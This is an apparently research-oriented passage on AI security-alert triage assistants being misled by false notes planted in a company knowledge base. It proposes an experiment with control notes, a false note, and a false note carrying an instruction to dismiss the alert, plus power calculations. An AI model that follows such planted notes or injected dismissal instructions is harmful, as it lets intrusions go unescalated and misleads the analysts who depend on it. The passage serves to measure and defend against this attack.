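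However, one note may not explain every alert. An approved scan explains why an account contacted many machines, but not why it created a new administrator or sent files abroad. Two attacks in Canale's simulation came to light through alerts that the note did not explain. If the note settles three of the five alerts together, with probability 0.5, and the other two remain independent, the company loses all five 12.5 per cent of the time.

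Case history could also cause one mistake to lead to others. If an analyst wrongly closes the first alert as an approved scan, Elastic's system presents that reason as the truth when the same rule fires again. This might lead to more dismissals even if someone had deleted the original note.

A second assistant wouldn't be a fully independent check either. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, all five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts. Given their individual miss rates, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts if their mistakes had been independent. All five used the same model, and no planted note was pushing them towards the same mistake.

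### An experiment that would measure the transfer

Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark would be a good starting point. It replays recorded logs, lets an assistant search them and hides the correct verdicts. It lacks a company's internal text, so researchers would have to add runbooks, closed tickets, a list of accounts and their purposes, and genuine notes about harmless activity. Without the genuine notes, an assistant could get a perfect score by ignoring every note. At a real company, an assistant that did this would send alerts about nightly maintenance back to the analysts.

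Each attack alert would go through the assistant several times, with a different note each time:

| Note in the knowledge base | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Measures how many attacks the assistant misses anyway |
| A true note about an unrelated system, similar in length and style | Shows whether any additional note changes the verdict |
| A false note that calls the activity approved | Tests false content |
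| The same false note with an instruction to dismiss the alert | Tests whether an instruction adds anything |

The researchers would repeat these tests with four versions of the evidence. In the first, nothing would contradict the false note. In the second, the list of accounts would show that the account only runs backups. In the third, the logs would show that the connections came from the wrong machine. The fourth would include both contradictions. The assistant would have to search for the notes itself, and the researchers would save every set of documents it retrieved and every log search it ran. These records would show whether the assistant had retrieved the list of accounts but followed the false note anyway, or whether the note had taken the list's place in the retrieved documents. They would also show whether the assistant had ever looked at the logs that exposed the intruder.

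They should also fix the wording of the notes before the test, and report any results from repeated attempts separately, as Canale did.

The main measure would be how many more attacks the assistant misses with a note than without one, on the same alerts. The researchers should also report how many harmless alerts the assistant escalates, since an assistant that escalated everything would never miss an attack. Other useful measures are how often the assistant cites the note, how often it reports a contradiction and how often it dismisses every alert from an intrusion.

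The test needs fewer alerts if each one is triaged both with and without the false note. Suppose the note changes 10 per cent of the attack alerts from escalated to dismissed, and chance variation changes 2 per cent from dismissed to escalated. If the alerts were independent, about 145 attack alerts would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

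But alerts from the same intrusion aren't independent. If each intrusion raises m alerts and their results have a correlation of ρ, the researchers need more alerts by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If each intrusion produces five alerts with a correlation of 0.5, the test would need three times as many alerts as it would if they were independent, or about 435 alerts from 87 intrusions. The benchmark's 225 attack alerts wouldn't be enough, because they all come from one simulated attack campaign. To show that a false note hides fewer than 1 per cent of intrusions, the researchers would need to test about 300 separate intrusions and find that the note hid none of them.

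Testing the analysts requires a separate trial like Bono's. One group would receive the assistant's wrong verdict with a link to the planted note, another would receive the same verdict without a source, and a third would receive no verdict. The researchers would record who opened the note, who checked the claim elsewhere and who still dismissed the alert.
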